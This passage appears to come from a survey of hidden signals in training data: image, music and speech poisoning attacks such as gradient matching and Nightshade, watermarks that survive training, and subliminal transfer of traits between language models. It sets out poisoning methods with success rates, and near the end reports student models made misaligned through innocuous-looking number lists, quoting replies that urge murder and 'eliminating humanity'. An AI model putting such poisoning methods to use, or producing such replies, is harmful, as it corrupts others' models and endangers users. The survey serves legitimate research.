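Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, works on networks trained from scratch. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. If the poisoner could slip the target into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would pull the weights towards the mistake. Instead, the poisoner alters other, correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Write g for the gradient from the mislabelled target and h for the combined gradient from the altered pictures. The search then tries to maximise the cosine of the angle between them:

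cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

A value of 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The developer then reduces the poisoner's loss by reducing the ordinary training loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that this happens at every step if the overall training gradient stays aligned with g and the steps are small enough. The proof does not guarantee success, because the poisoner can only arrange the alignment for one set of weights, taken from a network that has already finished training. In a real training run on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout, whereas on clean data it turned negative after the early phase.

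A gradient-matching attack altered 0.05% of ImageNet, roughly 640 of its 1.28 million pictures, changing pixel values by at most eight levels. New networks trained on the result gave the target picture the attacker's chosen wrong label 80% of the time. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the pictures were altered by up to 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and the feature-collision objective in 1.25%. People who know what to look for can often see a change of eight levels, but they would first have to find the altered pictures among more than a million others.

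This deliberate signal steers the network, but its effect is narrow. The network mislabels one photograph, for example calling an otter a Labrador, and otherwise behaves normally, whereas a preference for owls or bananas affects answers to many different prompts.

### Pictures with nothing left to teach

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs that nobody could usefully train on. They added noise that reduces a network's error almost to zero, unlike an adversarial example, which raises it. Because the error is so low, training on the picture changes the weights little. The search again has two levels, but both now minimise the same loss, one by adjusting the weights and the other by adjusting the noise.

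With changes of up to eight levels on every CIFAR-10 training picture, accuracy on normal test pictures fell from about 95% to 20%. Noise made with one network design did similar damage to two others and somewhat less to a fourth. The effect nearly vanished, however, once the set included some clean pictures:

| Share of pictures altered | Accuracy after training on the whole set | Accuracy after training on the clean pictures only |
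|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

When 80% of the pictures were altered, the network still learned enough from the remaining fifth. The noise makes the altered pictures nearly useless for training but does not corrupt what the network learns from the others. For the same reason, it works for a person who alters all of their own photographs. In a face-recognition set with 10,575 people, Huang and colleagues altered every picture of 50 of them. The trained system recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

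Even this selective version only stops the system from recognising the 50 people, without controlling whom they are mistaken for. The noise is also much less effective when developers train on adversarial examples, which raised accuracy on fully altered CIFAR-10 to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that adversarial training raises the loss that the noise had lowered, and proposes noise designed to withstand such training. Since adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, its success suggests that the original noise relied on them.

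### Glaze and Nightshade

Poisoning an image generator takes a different approach because the model is trained to draw pictures rather than sort them. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool of the same name for artists who do not want others to fine-tune a generator to copy their style. The software first restyles an artwork, for example as a Van Gogh oil painting, while keeping its subject and layout. It then searches for a small change to the original that brings its encoding close to that of the restyled version, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original below a limit. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, little of the permitted change goes toward anything else. A captioning program still described the altered works correctly.

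The restyled target also makes better use of a limited change to the image. An image generator's encoding is harder to shift than a face-recognition network's, because it has to preserve enough information to rebuild the whole picture, while a face-recognition network mainly represents identity. Earlier tools for hiding faces worked poorly on generators even when the changes were highly visible.

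*Glaze* reports tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, an open model of a different design. Over 93% of the artists surveyed thought the tool protected their styles effectively. Of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the changes small enough not to reduce the value of their work, which measures whether they would accept the changes rather than whether they could see them.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, applied a similar method to whole concepts. To make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs, they took real photographs of dogs with accurate captions and shifted each one's encoding towards that of a generated cat. A person still sees a dog captioned "dog", but the network that learns to remove noise receives something closer to a cat. The method needs fewer pictures because they all change the model's weights in a similar way. Ordinary dog photographs vary in breed,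 pose and background, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, whereas Nightshade's targets are all typical cats drawn by the same generator. Nightshade needed about 100 pictures per concept, compared with about 800 when the researchers adapted Glaze's method to the same purpose.

The attacks targeted 121 objects and art styles in four models. One latent diffusion model was trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures, while Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd were already trained and were each trained further on 100,000. The attacks succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. A hundred pictures are only 0.1% of the 100,000 used to update a model, although the number needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related things. DeepFloyd generates pixels directly, so a shift in a compressed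 encoding does not by itself explain why the attacks worked on it.

These success rates are weaker evidence of steering than they appear, because Shan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a classifier or a human rater judged that the picture failed to show what the prompt asked for. A shapeless blur would count as much as a clear picture of the wrong object. The evidence for steering comes from sample pictures, in which requests for cars produced cows, and from an analysis of a poisoned Stable Diffusion 2, in which the image region most strongly tied to the word "hat" was shaped like a banana. Some pictures were just malformed, including a dog with six legs. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL at once, it could no longer generate meaningful pictures. The same hidden signals can therefore steer a model or break it, depending on how many concepts they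 target.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, released in 2024, use encoders that store 16 numbers at each point instead of four. Shan and colleagues report that the changes transferred well among the models they tested, but a change tuned to an older encoder may shift a newer encoding less, or in another direction. Later researchers found that the changes made by both tools are regular enough for software to detect and partly remove. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examined how one such detector represents altered pictures. The detector grouped them mainly by what they showed, and the protection made a smaller difference within each group. This fits poorly with the idea that a network simply represents a poisoned picture of a dog as a cat, although a detector's internal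 representation may not resemble a generator's.

### Where poisons act when a model learns a new word

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied textual inversion, a very light form of fine-tuning that teaches a generator a new word, such as a name for someone's toy elephant, from a handful of pictures. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word and leaves the generator's weights fixed. The researchers tested six kinds of poison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with changes of up to 16 levels.

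The noise level of pictures in training ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). Training at either extreme does little to teach the new word. A picture without noise contains no information about the noise the network is supposed to predict, and when the input is pure noise, the network can simply return it. Most learning therefore happens at low to middle noise levels, up to about 600, where the poison also has most of its influence.

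Poisoning the pictures also made the word describe the whole image, including the background, instead of mainly the toy. The training error fell mainly in the region containing the toy when the pictures were clean, but by the same proportion inside and outside that region when they were poisoned.

Styborski and colleagues used a separate vision network to score how closely the generated pictures matched clean pictures of the object. The average score was 0.46 after training on clean pictures, 0.10 with the three strongest poisons and 0.29 to 0.33 with the others. Training only at noise levels of 600 and above raised the score to 0.25 and 0.23 for two of the strong poisons, both designed to increase the error in removing noise. The score rose only to 0.12 for the third, which shifts the picture's encoding towards an unrelated image as Glaze does, so avoiding the lower noise levels helps little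 when the encoding itself has moved.

These results concern spoiling. A low score shows that the model failed to learn the word's intended meaning, but it doesn't show that the model learned a meaning the poisoner chose.

### Changing which things appear together

Associative poisoning steers a generator without altering any pixels. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, swap whole pictures so that two features occur together more or less often, while each one remains as common as before. Suppose each picture either has or lacks feature A and feature B. The poisoner moves the same share, ε, into or out of each combination:

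| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | a + ε | b − ε |
| With A | c − ε | d + ε |

The share of pictures with A is still c + d, and the share with B is still b + d, so someone who counts each feature separately will find no change. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 29% of the training pictures showed men without high cheekbones and 13% showed men with them. Mohus and colleagues replaced the first group with women without high cheekbones, then replaced the same number of women who had high cheekbones with men who had them, so men still made up 42% of the set.

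The researchers trained ten generators of each type on the original set and ten on the poisoned one. A correlation of 0 means two features are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. The correlation between being male and having high cheekbones rose from −0.14 to 0.44 in pictures from one type of generator, and from −0.06 to 0.16 in pictures from a diffusion model. A standard measure of picture quality hardly changed.

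This version of the attack replaced 58% of the training set. In a test with another pair of features, Mohus and colleagues varied the share replaced and found a statistically reliable effect only above 10%. Both shares are much larger than the 0.05% used in gradient matching. Each picture is genuine and fully visible, and the only thing hidden is how often the features appear together, which a person looking through the pictures would not notice. A table counting every pair of features would reveal it, if someone knew which features to count.

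### Music and voice

Researchers have adapted several of these ideas to sound, where masking helps to hide the changes. HarmonyCloak, a tool for musicians, applies the idea of unlearnable examples to music. It is meant to spoil a generator's learning by adding noise that lowers the generator's training error, and it keeps the noise quiet enough that the music should mask it. Its developers tested it on models that compose written notes and on MusicLM, which generates audio. SafeSpeech does something similar for recordings of speech and is meant to stop others from fine-tuning a speech synthesiser on a person's voice.

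AntiFake, another voice tool, is closer to an adversarial example than to poisoning. It alters a recording so that a synthesiser copying the speaker from that sample produces someone else's voice. The synthesiser is already trained, and the recording does not permanently change it.

The clearest steering result in speech is VenoMave, an attack on speech recognition. It altered less than 0.17% of the training audio and made the trained recogniser transcribe a chosen, untouched recording as the attacker's digits or command in more than 80% of trials. Like gradient matching, it changes the model's response to one chosen input and does not give the model a new general preference.

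### Signals designed for a known model

Except for associative poisoning, these attacks rely on a search that uses a network the poisoner can inspect. Critics can reasonably object that such a search finds patterns that would almost never occur by chance, and that the results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary generated media. In the main tests of Nightshade, the poisoner used the attacked model's own encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the poisoner has full access to the victim's network, but other networks compute different features, so two pictures that collide in one network may not collide in another.

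The success of gradient matching also depends on the network's design. On a standard CIFAR-10 test with 1% of pictures altered by up to eight levels, poisons made with one design succeeded 45% of the time on new networks of that design, 36% on a similar design and only 8% on an older, quite different one. Geiping and colleagues used changes of up to 32 levels against a commercial Google service whose design they did not know. The wrong label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. Their measurements on clean data also support the objection, because ordinary photographs pushed the weights away from the chosen mistake later in training. Accidental steering towards a mistake this specific therefore seems unlikely.

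But poisons can work across designs if they are made with several designs at once. When the same researchers used three, success on the older design rose from 8% to 35%. Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* transfers even more easily, but it only has to give networks an easy shortcut, which is less demanding than getting them all to make the same error.

Associative poisoning answers part of the objection because it requires knowledge of the training set but not of the model. A biased generator could change how often features occur together in its output without anyone intending it, and a model trained on that output would probably learn the new pattern. The effect would probably be small if the generator supplied only a few per cent of the training data.

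Gradient matching also offers a more general test for incidental signals. Training data will steer a model towards a behaviour if they push its weights in much the same direction as explicit examples of that behaviour would, even if nobody designed them to. Ordinary photographs seldom do this, so a poisoner has to search for data that do. A biased model's output might do it already, if the fine-tuning that created the bias also subtly changed everything else the model generates, and if the model trained on that output is similar enough to the biased one to respond to those changes in the same way.

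## Watermarks that survive training

Nobody knows which pattern carried the preference for bananas, so nobody can search for it directly in the second model. Watermarks are the best-measured hidden signals in generated media because whoever adds one knows the pattern and has a detector for it. They can run the detector on a later model's output and calculate how likely the result would be by chance.

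A watermark is radioactive if it remains detectable in a model trained on marked data. The term comes from a method for tracing photographs, named after the radioactive markers doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

### Marking classifiers and generators

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to prove that someone had trained a classifier on their pictures. They tied the mark to each picture's category because, they argue, a classifier ignores whatever does not help it choose a category, and so would ignore an ordinary watermark. For each category, they picked a random direction u in a network's feature space, then altered the pixels of that category's pictures until their features moved slightly along u.

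A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights w for each category, and training on features shifted along u pulls w towards u. The test measures the cosine of the angle between w and u. If the classifier never saw the marked pictures, u is random with respect to w, and the cosine averages zero with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, chance cosines are typically about 0.04 in size. A small excess in one category could easily be chance, but a similar excess across ImageNet's 1,000 categories is very unlikely to be. A network trained from scratch arranges its features differently, so the researchers first used unmarked pictures to find a linear map between its features and those of the network used for marking.

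The mark was detectable when only 1% of the ImageNet training pictures carried it, with a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the network had seen no marked pictures. The network's accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of normal. With 1% of the pictures marked, the evidence was stronger in two other network designs and weaker in a third. The mark also survived distillation into a second network if at least 2% of the first network's training pictures had carried it.

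An image generator has to reproduce the look of its training pictures, so it should also learn a pattern that appears in all of them. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) tested this on GANs in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*. They trained one network to hide a string of 100 bits in a picture and another to read it back, then put the same string into every training picture. The generators trained on these pictures reproduced the string. The reading network recovered at least 98 of the 100 bits from their output in every case but one, where it recovered 93. Guessing would recover about 50. On one standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, a face generator scored 14.38 with the hidden string and 14.09 without it.

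Messages hidden by two older methods, which adjust the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, did not carry over to the new generator's pictures, even though every training picture contained one. Reading accuracy was 51% and 53%, about the level of guessing.

### Green lists

Text watermarks change the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Most later work builds on a scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which a program computes a number from the last few tokens and a secret key. The program uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every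 green token.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. The model therefore tends to choose a green token when several words would fit, but its choice hardly changes when only one does. The text reads as ordinary prose, and a reader cannot tell which words were green because the lists change at every step.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test computes

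z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. The same test works on pictures from an autoregressive model, because they also consist of tokens. Suppose a picture has 680 tokens and γ is 0.5. Without a watermark, about 340 should be green, give or take 13. The score z passes 4, a common threshold, at 393 green tokens, and an unmarked picture would reach that count about 3 times in 100,000.

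With more tokens, the test can detect a fainter trace. In the 680-token picture, 57.8% of the tokens have to be green. With γ at 0.25 and 600,000 tokens, 25.3% is more than enough. Researchers can therefore use the test to look for a watermark in a model that has only partly absorbed it.

### Marked text in a second language model

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They mixed these with unmarked pairs in varying proportions and fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on the mixtures.

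The usual detector works poorly on the student's own output. In the setting the researchers used, each green list depends on the two tokens before it. The list after "the old" is unrelated to the list after "in spring", so the student can have learned to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its training data. The researchers therefore gave the student marked text from the teacher and checked, at each position, whether the token it predicted next was green. They counted each combination of tokens only once, because repeated phrases could otherwise produce a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model never trained on marked text.

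Someone with the student's weights could detect the watermark with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked, even without knowing which texts the student had been trained on. Someone who could only read the student's answers needed about 10% of the text to be marked. If they knew which texts the teacher had supplied, 1% was enough in both cases.

The student seems to have memorised many small patterns rather than learned a general rule. The evidence was far stronger when the green list depended on one preceding token instead of two, and it almost disappeared when the list depended on four. A given sequence of four tokens appears less often in training than a given single token, because there are many more possible sequences. A student fine-tuned on marked English text also showed much weaker traces when it wrote in other languages.

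More intensive training and more passes through the data left a stronger trace of the watermark. Training with a variant of LoRA weakened the trace considerably, although it remained easy to detect. Further fine-tuning on text written by people also weakened the evidence, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports nearly the same strength of evidence for teachers with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights.

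Llama 1 and Llama 2 are different base models trained on different data, so this kind of transfer does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model. However, both models split text into the same tokens, and experiments with images suggest that a shared encoding of this kind is important.

### Pictures, pixels and compressed encodings

Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test on image generators in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*. They trained a second model on marked pictures from a first, then looked for the mark in the second model's own pictures. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, so a detection rate of 1% is equivalent to chance.

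They tested four existing watermarks for diffusion models. One, which they call Recipe, hides a string of bits in the first model's training pictures, much as Yu and colleagues did. Stable Signature adjusts a latent diffusion model's decoder so that every picture it produces carries a signature. Tree-Ring and PRC put a pattern into the random noise the model starts from, and PRC is designed so that nobody without the key can detect it. No suitable method existed for autoregressive models, so they adapted the green list to image tokens. Their lists held a quarter of the tokens, so a 680-token picture needs 216 green ones to pass the threshold, instead of the 393 it would need if the lists held half.

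| First model | Second model | Watermark | Detected in first model's pictures | Detected in second model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | Recipe | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | Stable Signature | 100% | 1% |
| Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | PRC | 100% | 1% |
| Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | Tree-Ring | 100% | 1% |
| Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | Tree-Ring | 100% | 80.4% |
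| Autoregressive (VAR, four sizes) | Same model | Green list | 94–97% | 36–38% |
| Autoregressive (RAR, four sizes) | Same model | Green list | 90–94% | 29–36% |

The pixel diffusion models worked on 32-by-32-pixel images, and the researchers trained the second one from scratch when testing Recipe. The watermark had already passed through one round of training to reach the first model's images, and it lost almost nothing in the second round. For the larger latent diffusion and autoregressive models, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model.

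A detection rate of 29–38% is low for a single picture, but across many pictures it is conclusive evidence that the model is marked. The detector should flag about one in 100 pictures from an unmarked generator, and here it would flag around 30.

The mark disappeared completely in latent diffusion models. Even after Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned one on a single marked picture for 800 passes, detection stayed at chance. The autoregressive models reproduced the mark every time in this test.

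They found two causes. The first is the autoencoder, the encoder and decoder together, which discards fine detail that barely affects how a picture looks. The Recipe mark consists of such detail. When they passed marked pictures through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone, detection fell from 100% to chance. The network that learns to generate pictures therefore never received the mark.

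The second cause affects the other three marks, which passed through the autoencoder intact but vanished when the second model learned to remove noise from the compressed encodings. Tree-Ring gives the clearest evidence that the compressed encoding matters, because it did reach a diffusion model that worked on pixels, even though the pictures had been drastically shrunk. It is less clear how noise removal erases the marks. The second model starts from its own noise, so it could pass on a Tree-Ring or PRC mark only if it had learned an equivalent pattern from the finished pictures.

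Autoregressive models have an advantage in passing on a watermark, because the watermark is a preference for certain tokens and the second model learns to predict tokens. However, this works only if both models use the same tokens. The watermark passed between small and large versions of one model family, but detection stayed at chance between the two families, which use different encoders. Even within a family, the encoding is imperfect. When the researchers converted a picture generated by RAR back into tokens, only about 65% matched the ones the model had chosen.

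One result in their appendix limits the finding about latent diffusion, because it shows that some hidden signals evidently can pass through a latent diffusion model, even twice. An existing method, DIAGNOSIS, warps pictures very slightly and trains a classifier to recognise the warp. Meintz and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 783 warped photographs of faces, and the classifier recognised the warp in all the pictures the model then generated. When they fine-tuned a second model on those pictures, the classifier recognised the warp in 75% of the second model's pictures. These looked much worse, which makes the method a poor watermark.

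### A mark in the bits

Later work by members of the same group weakens the negative finding further. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) marked pictures from Infinity, an autoregressive model that describes each token with 32 bits and predicts each bit separately. When they encoded a generated picture again, 77% of the bits matched the originals but only 2.4% of the tokens did, because a single wrong bit changes the whole token. They therefore sorted short bit sequences into green and red lists and nudged the model towards the green ones at every level of detail, from the rough layout to the finest texture. In one test, 57.6% of the sequences in marked pictures were green, against about half in unmarked pictures. The nudge they chose did not worsen standard measures of picture quality.

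Kerner and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on 1,000 marked pictures. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, they detected the mark in 99.7% of the pictures from a second copy of Infinity and in 98.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latent diffusion model that had erased the earlier marks. They attribute this to BitMark slightly changing every part of a picture, including its coarse structure, so that the mark does not depend on detail that the autoencoder discards. The mark also usually survived a removal tool that adds noise to the compressed encoding and then removes the noise. The same kind of tool removed most of Meintz and colleagues' token-based marks.

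So a latent diffusion model filters out only the hidden signals that its encoding or training fails to preserve. The banana preference could therefore still transfer, even though Wang and colleagues' student learned from the same kind of compressed encoding.

### Tones, echoes and voices

People can't hear sounds much below 20 vibrations a second (20 Hz), which makes it simple to hide a signal in audio. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, added a steady 10 Hz tone to half of a set of music clips and fine-tuned MusicGen, a music generator that predicts audio tokens, on the whole set. The tone was inaudible even though it carried about half as much power as the music, which would count as a huge change under a purely numerical limit on changes to the audio.

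They had this model and an unmarked one continue the music from the openings of the same 200 clips, then measured how well a simple detector could tell the continuations apart. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random clip from the marked model as more strongly marked than a random clip from the unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermark in half of the clips | Score |
|---|---|
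| 10 Hz tone, inaudible | 0.71 |
| 440 Hz tone, clearly audible | 0.78 |
| AudioSeal, applied once | 0.49 |
| AudioSeal, applied 50 times | 0.71 |

With the audible tone in only 10% of the clips, the score was still 0.68. But the openings also contained the tone, and even an unmarked MusicGen continues a tone it has just been given, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning made it do so more often and more loudly. The effect was specific to one pitch, since a model trained on the 440 Hz tone was no better than an unmarked one at continuing an 880 Hz tone.

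AudioSeal is a modern watermark that uses a neural network to generate a different faint sound for each recording. MusicGen's encoder removed most of it before training began. Applying the watermark 50 times to the same clip got it through the encoder, but software that predicts listeners' ratings then gave the audio a low score. As with Recipe, the encoder determined the result.

In *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024) used a technique from the 1990s, adding to each training recording a quieter copy of itself delayed by 50 to 100 samples (one or two thousandths of a second). The ear tends to merge an echo this short with the original sound. A standard calculation takes the logarithm of a recording's frequency spectrum and transforms it back, which turns the echo into a spike at its delay.

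They used recordings of drums, guitar and singing to train three kinds of model that turn any sound into a chosen instrument or voice. DDSP controls a simple synthesiser, RAVE compresses and rebuilds the sound, and Dance Diffusion removes noise from the waveform itself. All three reproduced the echo in their training data although the input sounds had none, which makes this a cleaner test than the one with MusicGen. The echo was strongest with DDSP and weakest with Dance Diffusion, the largest model, which also sometimes confused a delay of 75 samples with one of 76.

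In a harder test, the researchers mixed the drums, guitar and voice from three models of the same kind, each with its own echo, then separated them with software. They scored each echo by how many standard deviations its spike stood out from the values around it. For RAVE the correct echoes scored 9.3, 3.6 and 4.3 on average, and for Dance Diffusion 3.6, 2.9 and 1.0. In every track the correct echo scored higher than the others. The echo also survived when RAVE's training program shifted the pitch of half the clips at random, which alters the delay.

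All these marks change the waveform. *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mark is more likely to survive if it is part of the features that later models learn from. The system first converts speech into a semantic encoding, made up of 25 lists of 768 numbers per second, which represents features such as the words, rhythm and tone of voice. It adds the same small shift to every list in a recording, in a direction that encodes a 32-bit message, and then synthesises the speech again. Software rated the result as natural-sounding, but less similar to the original than recordings marked by other methods. A listener might notice the difference when comparing the two versions, but would have no reason to suspect a mark after hearing only the marked one.

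Li and colleagues fine-tuned three generators on 2,500 marked recordings each and tested whether the detector could distinguish 100 clips from each of them from clips made by an unmarked model. Guessing would give 50%. They did this with two collections of speech:

| Second model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, LibriSpeech | Accuracy, VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS (speech) | Full | 99.5% | 99.0% |
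| SemanticVocoder (general audio) | Full | 100% | 100% |
| SemanticVocoder (general audio) | LoRA | 100% | 100% |
| AudioLDM2 (general audio) | Full | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| AudioLDM2 (general audio) | LoRA | 84.5% | 91.5% |

The perfect scores for SemanticVocoder are the least informative, because LambdaMark uses that program to synthesise its marked speech. AudioLDM2, a latent diffusion model, is a better test because it plays no part in making the mark. An earlier radioactive watermark, AudioMarkNet, did no better than chance on it. LambdaMark was weaker on Spark-TTS, which works with discrete speech tokens. Even after Li and colleagues strengthened the mark, the detector recovered only 74% of the message bits, where guessing would recover half.

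The watermarks that survive training, in both images and audio, take a form that the second model's encoding preserves and recur across training examples in a way that the model can learn. Their loudness or size matters less. AudioSeal failed at its normal strength because the encoder removed it, while a millisecond echo, identical in every recording, carried over into three unrelated models.

### How common watermarks are

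Google adds its SynthID watermark to pictures, audio, video and text from its own generators, and in November 2025 it said it had watermarked more than 20 billion items since 2023. The experiments described here did not test SynthID. Whether a watermark survives training depends heavily on the type of watermark and model, so these results do not establish whether SynthID is radioactive.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The article does not prescribe a method, and it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving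 systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 until 2 February 2027 to comply.

The law is meant to make generated media recognisable, and a developer could use the marks to keep such media out of a training set. But a developer who does not filter will train on many hidden signals designed to withstand ordinary handling, such as compression and cropping. These signals are more likely than most to remain intact when the media reaches training.

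### From a mark to a preference

Radioactive watermarks establish the second premise, at least for some signals. Nobody looking at the data would have noticed the hidden strings in Yu and colleagues' pictures or the choice of green words in Sander and colleagues' text, and the developer of the second model did not intend it to learn them. The model learned them anyway, and a detector built in advance confirmed this with a result that chance cannot explain. Equally solid failures in the same kind of experiment show that a model does not always learn a signal present in its training data.

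Most of the image and audio studies marked every example in the second model's training or fine-tuning set. Results with less marked data are encouraging, since marking 1% of the data was enough to detect the mark in Sablayrolles and colleagues' classifiers, and 5–10% was enough in language models.

The third premise requires the signal to steer the new model as well. A green-list mark does change behaviour in a narrow sense, because the new model chooses certain words more often. But a random number generator draws up a new list for every context, so a word that is green after one phrase can be red after another, and the changes do not add up to a preference for any subject or opinion.

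Sander and colleagues' tests of the student model fit this. Its average score on four tests of factual questions, arithmetic and programming was 15.8 after fine-tuning on unmarked text and 15.7 when all the text was marked. On a broader test of knowledge, it scored 33.6 with no marked text, 35.0 with half marked and 31.0 with all marked, so there was no steady trend. These tests would not detect a new preference, such as a favourite animal, but nothing in how the lists are made would produce one.

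A model could learn to associate a mark with particular content if the mark appeared with some kinds of content and not with others. Sablayrolles and colleagues used a separate mark for each category of picture, and their classifiers learned the connection. Adding a category's mark to an unrelated picture should therefore raise the score for that category, though ordinary pictures without the mark would be classified much as before. Tralie and colleagues tried something similar with singers, giving most of the men's recordings one echo and most of the women's another. When they played RAVE a man and a woman it had not been trained on, it reproduced the matching echo more strongly for each.

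In that experiment, the voice triggered the echo. A hidden signal would steer a generator only if the reverse happened, and learning the signal changed the songs, images or words the model produced without anyone asking for the change. A watermark detector cannot reveal such a change because it measures only the watermark.

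## Traits passed on through unrelated text

Subliminal-learning experiments test whether a new model acquires a known behaviour through a pattern that nobody designed, whereas watermark experiments test whether it reproduces a known pattern. The idea builds on work about distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers contain information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but even less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Researchers came to call this information "dark knowledge".

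Hinton and colleagues trained a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for handwritten digits, leaving out every picture of a 3. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits. Those probabilities were directly related to the digit 3, whereas lists of numbers have no apparent connection with owls.

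### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in April 2026. They made a teacher by either fine-tuning a language model or giving it a standing instruction, for example that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They discarded any of the teacher's number lists that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest without the owl instruction.

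According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked in various ways for its favourite animal. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, named it 12% of the time. Both students trained on lists of numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's instruction. Other animals and trees gave similar results, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

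Not every trait transfers. In one of the original tests, preferences for only 7 of 18 animals did, according to Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*. These included bears, cats and penguins, but not bulls, dogs or lions. In an online discussion of their results, Cloud and colleagues said they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour, and that a student trained on an owl-lover's numbers might come to like other birds more. Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured such spillover systematically in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They found clusters of related traits, with students sometimes acquiring a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

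One participant in that discussion repeated the owl experiment and then asked the student for its *least* favourite animal. It answered "owl" about 1% of the time, which the original model practically never did. Asking for a three-letter word had a similar result. The student may therefore have become more likely to say "owl" without coming to favour owls. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by also measuring the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts. The probability increased much more after questions about preferences. A general habit of saying the word therefore can't explain most of the effect, but a loose association between owls and questions about animals might, and either would count as steering.

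The effect can also depend on wording unrelated to animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 10,000 lists for each student. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. But this happened only when the questions came with the same introductory text as the training lists, which told the model that it was Qwen and a helpful assistant. Without that text, the figure fell to 12.9%, so a developer who left it out of testing could easily miss the preference.

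### Harmful advice from harmless numbers

A favourite animal is convenient to measure, but developers worry more about misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what they or their users want. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Cloud and colleagues had such a model produce lists of numbers and removed those with unpleasant associations, but a student model trained on the lists still became misaligned. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed to end suffering "by eliminating humanity".

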